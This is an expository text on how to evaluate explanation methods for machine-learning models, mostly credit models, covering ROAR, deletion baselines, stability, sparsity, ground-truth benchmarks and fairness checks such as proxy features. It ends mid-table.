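If a model's accuracy collapses after a tester blanks out part of each image, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may simply be unable to handle images with blank patches. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed *ROAR* (remove and retrain) to separate the two explanations:

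1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the result of removing the same share of pixels at random.

Removing the features that a good method ranks as most important should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of gradient methods on three image datasets. They removed features at five levels, from 10% to 90%, and trained five models each time.

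The random comparison showed why retraining matters. The image network ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 90% of each image removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random removal under ROAR, and often did worse. Two methods that combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image did far better. Hooker and colleagues also created artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with ROAR it did not fall until the informative features began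 to be removed.

However, ROAR evaluates explanations of one model by training others. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR tests which features matter to accuracy rather than to a particular prediction. A bank could use ROAR to compare explanation methods, but not to check the reasons it gave applicant 1272. Overlapping features can also hide the loss of an important one, as they can when a bank drops a column and retrains.

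The pattern of replaced values can also reveal the label. If an explanation method usually marks late payments as important for Bad applicants but not for Good ones, the new model could learn that a replaced value in that column means Bad. Accuracy would then stay high, and a good explanation method would score poorly.

The result also depends on how the data represents the information, according to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). For example, a bank could record a couple's two incomes, or their total and their difference. Both pairs of columns contain the same information, but removing one column takes away different information in each case.

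Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it deals with the unfamiliar inputs directly. It requires a lot of computation for large models, but not for the small credit network.

### How the baseline changes a ranking of methods

Deletion and insertion tests are much cheaper, so researchers often use them to decide which explanation method is best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined whether the answer depends on the baseline. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 images, and calculated the deletion scores again for each baseline. They worked with 11 baselines in all, of four kinds:

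- random noise
- a single colour, such as black or the average of the dataset
- local changes, such as shuffling nearby pixels
- changes to the image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up

The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could make a particular method look good by choosing a baseline that favoured it. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

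Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable ranking, and Møller and colleagues use this difference. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 methods and 10 baselines and found that the rankings still changed. They suggest that the rankings looked stable in the earlier work because it had not included baselines that remove a lot of information.

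Møller and colleagues got a more reassuring result. On one network, the scores of three methods changed considerably depending on whether the baseline was noise, zero or blur, but the methods' ranking stayed the same. However, they had trained the top-ranked method on those same three baselines, which are a small sample.

The problem also affects tabular data. Bhatt and colleagues calculated faithfulness correlations for a model that predicts sepsis from 17 medical measurements. In one comparison, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.84, when the baseline was zero. When the baseline was the training average, DeepLIFT scored 0.54 and a version of Shapley values scored highest, at 0.58. On two datasets with simpler tests, KernelSHAP scored highest with both baselines.

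### Why insertion only looks stable

On the ResNet-50, changing the baseline hardly affected how methods ranked on the insertion test. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of baseline values, which is unlike anything in the training data. Whatever the baseline, methods do well if the first pixels they restore turn the image into something the network can handle.

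Each image's unusualness was measured by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. The stable insertion ranking therefore largely reflects how methods perform on highly unusual images. Insertion was somewhat less stable on the vision transformer.

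### A proof with a linear model

Picard and colleagues proved that even for a linear model, different baselines make different explanation methods optimal, so the problem doesn't come only from the complexity of neural networks.

In a linear model with a baseline of zero, removing a feature lowers the output by its weight times its value. Removing the features with the largest products first gives the best possible deletion score. Integrated gradients starting from zero gives exactly this order, as do multiplying the gradient by the input, replacing one feature at a time with zero, and averaging the model's output over random masks.

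If the tester adds random noise to a feature instead, the expected change in the output depends only on the weight, not on the feature's original value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best method is then *saliency*, which ranks features by the gradient alone, or a version that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

A model with two features shows how saliency and weight times value can rank features differently. Feature A has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, while B has a weight of 1 and a value of 5, so the output is 3 + 5 = 8. Saliency ranks A first, but weight times value ranks B first. The table gives the expected output after each of the two removal steps, and a lower total is better.

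| Change to each feature | A first | B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | B, then A |
| Lower by 0.5 on average | 6.5 + 6 = 12.5 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 | A, then B |
| Raise by 0.5 on average | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 | 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 | B, then A |

The last row shows a mistake in the paper's proof. The proof uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so removing the smallest weight first gives the lowest deletion score. This order is the reverse of the saliency ranking, which is optimal if the noise lowers the features, as in the second row. The main conclusion still holds because the best order depends on the baseline even when the model and the input stay the same.

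The proof also shows how a comparison can unintentionally favour some methods. Those that represent removed features with zero get the best deletion score when the tester also uses zero.

### Removing information without creating unnatural inputs

Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline to remove as much information as possible while keeping the image ordinary enough for the network. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and ordinariness by the distance to the nearest training image. The existing baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images, and none did well on both measures.

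A blank patch may still affect a network's prediction. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 images made entirely of baseline values, it confidently assigned many of them to a class. Black, for example, may count as evidence for some objects.

Another approach is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model, but this can restore the removed information. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow as important. The tester removes the snow, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The network's answer stays the same, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. In another example, one explanation marked random pixels and another marked a coherent area, but the reconstructions were so similar that both would get nearly the same deletion score.

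Picard and colleagues concluded that a baseline should depend on the network but not on the image being explained. To generate one, they search for an image that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer's output depends almost entirely on its own bias terms. To keep the image fairly natural, the search keeps each frequency's strength at the dataset average and adjusts only how the frequencies line up.

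The resulting baseline removed information more effectively than the existing ones while staying closer to the training images. It still has several limitations:

- The search may stop at an image that is not the best one.
- Each network needs its own baseline. The images for nine networks looked very different, so scores for two networks are hard to compare.
- Generating the image requires access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.
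- A better balance between the two goals does not prove that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct, because nobody knows the true ranking.

Picard and colleagues tested only image networks. A bank could search for an applicant record that brings its credit network's activations close to zero, but tabular data has no frequencies to keep the record realistic, so the search might return an impossible one, such as an applicant with more satisfactory accounts than total accounts.

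### Choosing and reporting a baseline

The purpose of a credit explanation narrows the choice of baseline, which gives lenders an advantage over researchers who work with images. In the US, a lender that refuses an application has to give the main reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the baseline should reflect the standard for approval. The official interpretation of the rules supports this, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

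Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo instead illustrated their method with a favourable baseline profile, set at the 75th percentile of every feature. When an applicant is compared with such a strong profile, a feature can look like a main reason for refusal even if the applicant's value would have been good enough to pass. Their method also allows a baseline closer to the pass mark, which Shanklin and colleagues prefer.

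These rules would help a bank avoid the main problems:

1. **Start from the reader's question.** For a refusal, use applicants who narrowly passed. To check which features a model relies on in general, use a varied sample of past applicants.
2. **Use real records where possible.** Take the replacement values from actual applicants and average the results over many of them. Replace related features together, and never treat a code such as −7 as an ordinary number.
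3. **Run the model on the baseline itself.** If it is supposed to represent an approved applicant, the model should approve it.
4. **Choose the baseline before seeing any scores.** Use the same one for every explanation method in a comparison, and note which methods already use it in their own calculations.
5. **Repeat the test with several reasonable baselines.** If the best method changes, report that the test did not find a winner.
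6. **Include a random ranking.** An explanation method that can't beat it has not shown that it found anything.
7. **Report enough for someone else to repeat the test.** This means the exact baseline values or how the tester drew them, the output measured, whether high or low is better, and how many features each step removed. An average score should come with the results for each baseline, since a score of 0.6 could come from 0.6 every time or from 0.97 and 0.23.

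## Other scores, and what to do when scores disagree

Some scores don't require choosing a baseline because they don't involve removing features. They measure whether similar applicants get similar explanations, how simple an explanation is, whether it depends on the model at all, or how well it matches a known right answer.

### Stability

Two applicants with almost identical records should usually get almost identical reasons. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed *maximum sensitivity*, the largest change in the explanation when the record changes slightly:

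max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all records y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the list of feature scores for record x, ‖ ‖ is usually straight-line distance, and r is the largest change to the record that the tester allows. A lower value is better. The *local Lipschitz estimate*, which Alvarez-Melis (2018) had proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also divides by the size of the change:

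max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ÷ ‖y − x‖

Suppose an applicant's feature scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and a near-copy's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance between the explanations is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04), or about 0.22. If the two records are 0.1 apart, maximum sensitivity is 0.22 and the Lipschitz estimate is 2.2, provided the tester finds no other near-copy that gives a higher value for either.

Because a computer can't try every nearby record, Yeh and colleagues take a random sample and report the largest change in the explanation, so the true maximum may be higher. Alvarez-Melis found that most explanation methods of the time were not robust, but compared them with one another instead of setting a pass mark, because the acceptable amount of change depends on the application.

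Both scores have a serious weakness, which is that explanations that never change get a perfect score of zero. A bank could get that score by telling every refused applicant that their credit history was too short. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation by this standard is a "vacuous constant explanation".

A correct explanation sometimes has to change. In the two-clause rule set, a risk score of 72 alone is enough for a Bad rating, but at 73 the rating also depends on the number of satisfactory accounts. For someone with 17 accounts, raising the risk score from 72 to 73 adds a second feature to the explanation, even though the rating stays the same.

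A developer can make any method more stable by averaging its explanations over nearby records. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging usually lowered infidelity too, so stability and faithfulness do not always conflict. Sarpong and Commey argue that the conflict is instead between describing the model at one exact record and describing it across the surrounding area. For the applicant with a score of 72, an averaged explanation would give some importance to the number of accounts, although no number of accounts could change that person's rating.

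### Simplicity

Other scores measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. For the *entropy* score, the tester ignores the signs of the importances, turns them into shares of the total, and calculates

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is feature i's share. Importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give shares of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 and an entropy of 0.94. If one feature had all the importance, entropy would be 0. If all three were equal, it would be ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three features.

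*Sparseness* is the opposite, so a high value means a simple explanation. A common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With n importances in order from smallest to largest, it is

Σ (2i − n − 1) |φᵢ| ÷ (n Σ |φᵢ|)

The same three importances score 0.8 ÷ 2.7, or 0.30. Equal importances score 0, and a single important feature out of three scores 0.67.

Neither formula refers to the model, so an explanation that attributes every prediction to the same irrelevant feature gets the best possible score on both. The number of features also limits the scores. Entropy can reach 1.10 with three features and 3.14 with the 23 in the FICO file, so a tester comparing datasets should divide entropy by its maximum.

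### Scrambling the model's weights

*Randomisation tests* can detect explanations that do not depend on the model. The tester explains a prediction, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, explains the same case again and compares the two rankings. If the ranking barely changes, it probably did not depend on what the network had learned. The tester can randomise all the weights at once or one layer at a time. A rule set has no weights, but a developer can shuffle the Good and Bad labels, train a new rule set and compare the explanations.

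The similarity scores that AI Explainability 360 shows beside ProtoDash's examples would fail this test. The scores comparing Robert with James would not change, because the formula uses only the two applicants' records.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, since random scores also change when the weights do. Three useless explanations show why a tester needs more than one kind of score:

| Explanation | Stability | Simplicity | Randomisation test |
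|---|---|---|---|
| The same score for every feature | Perfect | Worst possible | Fails |
| All the importance on one fixed feature | Perfect | Perfect | Fails |
| New random scores each time | Poor | Fairly poor | Passes |

Even together, these three checks cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. If a software fault reversed the sign of every importance, applicants would be told that their late payments had helped them. None of the checks would detect the fault, because the stability and simplicity scores would stay the same and the explanation would still change when the model's weights changed.

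### Tests with a known right answer

Nobody has a complete and correct explanation of a bank's neural network to compare other explanations with, so researchers create problems for which they know the correct one.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a free benchmark that includes such problems. It compares six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, and uses random scores as a control. One of its seven real datasets is a version of the FICO file with 9,871 applications.

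A network may not use the features that determine the outcomes in its data, so knowing those features is not enough to judge an explanation of the network. Suppose outcomes depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network could predict accurately from C and D alone. An explanation that named C and D would be right about the network, but a benchmark based on the data would mark it wrong.

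Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by generating artificial cases in widely separated clusters, with independent features. In each cluster, a random list of zeros and ones determines which features count, and random weights set how much. They proved that any accurate model trained on these data will match the intended explanation.

That explanation applies within a cluster. A feature that doesn't matter there may still help the model recognise which cluster a case belongs to. A method that compares the case with a distant baseline could correctly give that feature some importance and get a lower score as a result.

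OpenXAI also tests explanations of logistic regressions, using the model's coefficients as the right answer. One score, *feature agreement*, is the share of the most important features that the explanation and the coefficients have in common. If the three largest coefficients are for A, B and C, and an explanation's top three features are A, C and D, the score is two-thirds. Stricter versions also require the same order or the same signs.

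In August 2026, Rawal and colleagues objected that a logistic regression has the same coefficients for every applicant, so explanations that never vary score well on this test. The test favours gradient methods and LIME, which can recover the coefficients, over SHAP. Using data on reoffending, they compared people who differed in only one or two features but received different predictions. The importances from SHAP and their own method changed between these people, while those from LIME and integrated gradients did not.

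Part of that result may come from the software. The usual formula for integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the person's value and the baseline, so its scores should vary between people. Constant scores suggest that OpenXAI's version leaves out the multiplication. Rawal and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since their own method behaves like SHAP in this comparison.

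OpenXAI's coefficients still correctly describe how much the model's output changes when a feature increases by one unit. In the model that adds two points of risk for every recent credit inquiry, the coefficient is 2 for every applicant. The Shapley value is 4 for an applicant with five inquiries and 0 for one with the average of three, because it measures how far an applicant's inquiries move the output from the average. This is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know when asking "why me?" If LIME beats SHAP on OpenXAI's test, that shows that LIME's values are closer to the coefficients, not that LIME is more faithful. Users can also leave out the disputed scores, since OpenXAI includes neural networks and scores that don't require a known correct explanation.

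### Taking the right answer from the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, obtain the right answer by changing the input and measuring the model's response. They tried this on three kinds of data:

- **Silhouettes.** The pictures show artificial birds made of parts such as wings and a beak. A part's true importance is the change in the model's output when the researchers remove it. The dataset's design puts birds with missing parts in the training data, so the altered pictures are not strange to the network.
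- **Time series.** Each series records the distance from the bird's centre to its outline, point by point. The researchers remove a part from the picture and then redraw the series.
- **Tables.** Each case has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in output when its value falls by one step.

The main score, *similarity*, compares each feature's share of importance in the explanation with its true share and adds up the smaller of the two across all features, so a perfect match scores 1. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 compared with true shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8.

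| Method | Tables | Time series | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | Not tested | 0.378 |
| LORE (rules fitted near one case) | 0.784 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | Not tested | 0.380 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | Not tested | 0.380 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.007 | 0.342 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.442 | 0.293 |
| RISE (average over random masks) | Not tested | 0.522 | 0.343 |
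| T-SHAP (SHAP for time series, better version) | Not tested | 0.424 | Not tested |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. KernelSHAP did very badly on time series, possibly because the set-up treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature.

On the silhouettes, two scores disagreed even though both compared the explanations with the same right answer. LIME came last on similarity but first on a version of ROC-AUC, scoring 0.932 while the gradient methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. LIME divided each picture into regions and gave the background little or no importance, which raised its ROC-AUC score. But it distributed importance badly among the parts of the bird, which lowered its similarity score.

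The gradient's near-perfect result on tables needs a similar caution. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and the right answer here is the effect of a change of 0.01, so the two are almost the same calculation. The outcome in these data depends on whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. When x₁ is 1, the first term contributes 0.5, most of what the case needs. But the curve is almost flat there, so lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006. When x₃ is 0.5, its term contributes just 0.09, yet one step down reduces the sum by 0.0014. If the network followed the formula, the benchmark would make x₃ more than 20 times as important as x₁. A method that compared the case with a baseline of zero would rank them the other way round and lose marks.

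Yeh and colleagues had already proved a general version of this point for infidelity. If the tester changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient gets the best score. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation is the one that measures how much the model's output changes each time. If the tester chooses random groups of features in a particular way, Shapley values score best. Two scores can therefore disagree because they favor explanations that measure different things.

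### Four scores on tabular data

Pereira and colleagues found such disagreements on real tabular data. They trained a logistic regression and two kinds of tree model on each of 32 datasets, then selected up to five cases per class that all three models got right and five that all three got wrong. The table gives the range of average scores across groups of models with similar predictive performance. I reversed the signs in the first row because the study reported faithfulness with lower values as better.

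| Score | Better | LIME | KernelSHAP | One feature removed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Selectivity (features removed cumulatively) | Low | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Entropy | Low | 2.43 to 4.97 | 2.57 to 5.22 | 1.48 to 3.18 |

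Removing one feature at a time looks far more faithful than the other methods in the first row, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the test uses much the same procedure as the explanation. When they removed features cumulatively in the test, the method's advantage almost disappeared. The method was usually stable but occasionally very unstable. In one group of models its maximum sensitivity reached 72.6, while LIME's never exceeded 2.1.

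LIME was more stable than KernelSHAP but less faithful, as we would expect if its explanations responded too little to the model. KernelSHAP's instability may be partly noise, since it had only 200 samples per explanation for datasets averaging 93 features. In Patel's experiment on income predictions, which used the same records in each run, KernelSHAP's rankings were more stable than LIME's.

Small differences in these sensitivity figures mean little. For the best-performing models, LIME's average sensitivity on correctly predicted cases was 0.374 and its maximum sensitivity was 0.344. A maximum cannot be lower than the average of the same values, so the two figures must come from different random changes or different settings.

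Scores also tended to rise with the number of features, which had a correlation of 0.71 with entropy and weaker positive correlations with the other scores. Much of the correlation with entropy arises because the highest possible entropy increases with the number of features, from 1.4 for the dataset with 4 features to 7.5 for the one with 1,776. Sensitivity can also rise with the number of features if the tester does not rescale it, because the straight-line distance doubles when four times as many features each change by the same amount. A bank therefore cannot conclude from raw scores that explanations of its 23-feature model are better than those of a model with 200 features.

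### Scoring prototypes

Feature scores are not the only explanations that need testing. ProtoScore, the tool by Monke and colleagues, scores networks that classify a case by comparing it with learned prototypes. It has nine criteria, mostly based on distances in the network's internal representation:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the network gives a case and its prototype the same label |
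| Consistency | How close the prototypes stay when the developer retrains the network |
| Continuity | Whether a case keeps the same prototype after small random changes |
| Contrastivity | How far apart the prototypes are |
| Covariate complexity | How well each prototype fits its own cluster and not others |
| Compactness | How few prototypes there are |
| Confidence | How close cases are to their prototypes |
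| Input completeness | The share of clusters that have a representative prototype |
| Cohesion | How clearly the data separate into clusters |

Several of the formulas use an exponential to turn a quantity into a score between 0 and 1. For example, compactness for M prototypes is exp(−0.08 × (M − 1)), so four prototypes score 0.79 and ten score 0.49. A network with only one prototype would score 1 on compactness, and also 1 on continuity because every case would get the same explanation.

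Consistency scores are also hard to compare between networks with different internal scales. Consistency is exp(−average distance), so an average distance of 0.5 scores 0.61. If a second network made the same predictions but all its internal numbers were twice as large, its average distance would be 1 and its score 0.37.

ProtoScore's total is the plain average of the nine criteria, and Monke and colleagues warn that it can hide weaknesses. In the first pair of models they list for heartbeat recordings, the methods MAP and MSP had totals of 0.65 and 0.59. MSP had perfect correctness, compared with 0.69 for MAP, but scored 0 on input completeness because none of its prototypes was close enough to the centre of a cluster. Without that criterion, MSP would rank higher, with an average of 0.66 compared with 0.64 for MAP.

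ProtoScore can't score ProtoDash, but a bank could apply the idea behind continuity by making small, realistic changes to an applicant's record and checking whether ProtoDash still returns the same past applicants.

### A card for describing metrics

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the review covers more than 400 individual metrics.

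*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, May 2026) examines eleven surveys of such metrics and finds that researchers use the same name for different calculations and different names for the same property. Papers often introduce a metric without stating what it is meant to measure or when it is valid, and some provide no code. The paper proposes that every paper with a new metric include a one-page card, and it provides a completed card for the deletion score.

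| Part of the card | What it records | Entry for the deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, property, level of evaluation | Measures faithfulness; functionally-grounded |
| Scope and context | Setting and assumptions | Feature scores for images and text; assumes that the baseline is meaningful and does not itself break the model |
| Implementation and validation | Code, evidence, ways to game the metric, known failures | Code available; very sensitive to the baseline; a method could pick features whose removal makes the input unnatural; correlated features mislead it |
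| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, how to handle conflicts, when not to use it | Takes priority over insertion if the user needs to know which features the model cannot do without; unsuitable as the only test |

The entry on gaming is the most useful because researchers have to consider how a bad explanation could get a good score. For maximum sensitivity, they would list the constant explanation, which scores well because it doesn't change with the input.

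The example also mistakenly treats a high deletion score as good, when a low one is better. As a result, the card's warning that correlated features can make a good explanation's score too low is wrong, because they would make it too high. Adding a field to the template for whether high or low scores are better would help prevent this mistake.

Gipiškis and Kurasova recommend starting with workshops and adding the card to the checklists that conferences already use. The card doesn't determine which properties an explanation should have, but a bank could still fill one in for each metric it uses, even if the metric's inventors didn't.

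### A procedure for conflicting scores

Suppose the bank is choosing between LIME and KernelSHAP to explain refusals, and finds, like Pereira and colleagues, that LIME is more stable and KernelSHAP more faithful. It could proceed as follows:

1. Name the property that matters most to the reader. A refused applicant needs the real reasons, so faithfulness comes first. Stability is a minimum requirement, and simplicity matters less because the bank will report only a few reasons anyway.
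2. Choose the metrics and their settings before seeing any results. Write down whether high or low is better, and how large a difference has to be to count.
3. Check whether a metric repeats one method's own calculation. If it does, add another that works differently, such as one that removes features in groups.
4. Score two controls alongside the real methods: random importances and one fixed explanation for every applicant. If a control does as well as the real methods on a metric, that metric cannot justify choosing between them.
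5. Repeat each explanation on an unchanged record to measure its random noise. If KernelSHAP is unstable even then, use more samples and run the tests again.
6. Report every score separately, including those that favour the rejected method, and state which property decided the choice.

If KernelSHAP is still more faithful and meets the minimum for stability, the bank should choose it, even if LIME has a better average across all metrics. If neither method beats random importances on faithfulness, the bank should use neither to explain refusals. It could look for another method or go back to a model its staff can read directly. Tests with applicants can then show whether people understand the reasons, but they can't correct reasons that misdescribe the model.

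## Finding ethical problems that an explanation does not show

An explanation can describe a credit model correctly and still not show that the model disadvantages a group of people. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in one area and 30% in another, and never learns which of two ethnic groups anyone belongs to. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in the first area, the approval rates are:

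- group A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%
- group B: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

Interventional Shapley values would correctly give group membership a score of zero, because changing someone's group but not their area would not change the decision. Faithfulness tests would not reveal a problem either, since the explanation is faithful. Area is a *proxy feature*, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. The gap in approvals appears only when someone counts them by group.

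The ratio of the two rates is 45/70, or 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of a harmful effect. The ratio does not settle whether the lender did anything wrong, because both groups have the same approval rate within each area, and people in the second area may default more often. Somebody has to decide whether area is an acceptable reason for the gap, and check whether another model could predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap.

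### A proxy in a readable model

A similar dispute in Massachusetts ended in a settlement announced on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The student-loan company Earnest had scored refinancing applicants partly on the average default rate of borrowers from their college. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state alleges that this scoring penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest did not test its models for such effects. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and test its lending models every year.

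People chose the features and weights in Earnest's scorecard model, which had a separate subscore for the college default rate. The model was directly interpretable, so anyone who read the scorecard could have seen this feature, but finding how it affected approvals by race would still have required comparing outcomes across racial groups.

The state also alleges that applicants received wrong reasons for refusals. Staff chose reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the educational features in the models. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Until June 2023, a separate rule rejected anyone without at least a green card before they could submit a full application. Even a perfect explanation of the risk score would not have revealed that rule, because these applicants never received a score.

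US law on unequal outcomes between groups is changing. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, while *disparate impact* means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a group without a legitimate justification. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that the act, the main federal law against credit discrimination, does not cover disparate impact. Opponents of this interpretation had told the agency that disparate-impact claims were especially important as lenders adopted AI. Some supporters replied that the act still protects people from lenders who intentionally use a proxy for a protected characteristic.

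The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October to challenge it. State laws and the Fair Housing Act can still apply, and the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Act. The lawsuit may change who is liable for a gap like the one in the example, but a lender still has to measure approvals by group to find the gap.

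### What explanation tools could show in 2021

Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, examined whether explanation tools could help people find such problems. They drew up a nine-item rubric and applied it to AI Explainability 360, LIME, the coefficients of a logistic regression and the feature importances of a random forest. The test data came from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and contained 6,167 records with eight features, including race and gender.

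| Rubric item | Tools that met it |
|---|---|
| Shows imbalances in the data | LIME, AI Explainability 360 |
| Identifies influential features | All four |
| Reveals faults in preprocessing | None |
| Shows the effect of attributes the user marks as sensitive | None |
| Shows how the choice of model affected the result | None |
| Uses a fairness metric to assess the whole model | AI Explainability 360 |
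| Identifies its target audience | AI Explainability 360 |
| Presents explanations that the audience can use | All four |
| Offers several types of explanation | AI Explainability 360 |

AI Explainability 360 met six items on the rubric, LIME met three, and the two simple models met two each. The rubric covers only whether a tool has a feature, not how well the feature works. In the paper's table, LIME meets the item for showing imbalances, but the text says LIME cannot detect biased data. If the text is right, LIME met only two items, the same number as each simple model.

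The mark AI Explainability 360 received for a fairness metric is also puzzling. The toolkit's own two metrics, faithfulness correlation and monotonicity, do not compare groups, and the paper doesn't name the function the mark is based on.

The COMPAS explanations differed in how much they revealed about race. In the logistic regression, being under 25 and being African American contributed most to a "High Risk" label, which should make a reader suspicious. The random forest's feature importances did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. LIME attributed a neural network's high-risk label for one person to prior offences, time in jail and age. Deleting the race column would have removed the warning from the logistic regression, but the model could still have used features correlated with race.

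Alikhademi and colleagues recommend that tools add the missing preprocessing check, which would compare the raw data with the processed data. For the FICO file, this comparison could reveal that the code for "never missed a payment" had become the number 0.

Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, described six of the nine items as functions that explanation tools did not yet fully provide, but took this from the 2021 paper and did not retest the tools. Version 0.3.0 of AI Explainability 360 mainly added methods for time series and for comparing two models, which were not designed to fill these gaps. A bank considering any toolkit can check the current release for the three missing items.

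### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method with a high average score can still describe a model badly for one group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness as how often the simple model behind an explanation made the same prediction as the original model. The table shows how many percentage points below the average LIME's faithfulness was for the worst-served group.

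| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps were generally small for the logistic regression, probably because LIME uses linear models and logistic regression is close to linear. For the neural network that predicted income, LIME was 20.6 points less faithful for one sex than for the other. The group with the less faithful explanations was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the data. Men are the larger group in this dataset, so a bank should check its large groups as well as its small ones.

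SHAP's gaps were zero when it used every feature, because its scores add up to the model's output for each person. The gaps grew when Balagopalan and colleagues simplified the explanations by using fewer features. A lender that reports only a few reasons should therefore check the shortened explanation as well as the full set of scores.

Surrogates for the whole model were also less faithful for some groups than for others. For the bar-exam network, an additive surrogate was 13.5 points less faithful for the worst-served racial group than on average. Giving more weight in training to cases that LIME's local models had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Balancing the groups before training a tree surrogate usually made little difference, but in one case it made the gap much larger.

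In a simulation, larger gaps in faithfulness led to larger differences between groups in the accuracy of decisions. This supports the concern but does not show how real loan officers would behave. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes comparing the stability and simplicity of explanations across groups as well. It does not treat a difference in simplicity as a problem in itself, since one group's decisions may depend on more features.

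### Misleading reassurance about fairness

An unfaithful surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a simple relationship for two groups:

gap in the surrogate − gap in the model = average error for group A − average error for group B

Here, a gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, and an error is the surrogate's prediction minus the model's. Suppose a surrogate imitates the lender's model in the opening example. It wrongly predicts refusal for 10% of group A and approval for 10% of group B, and copies every other decision.

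| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
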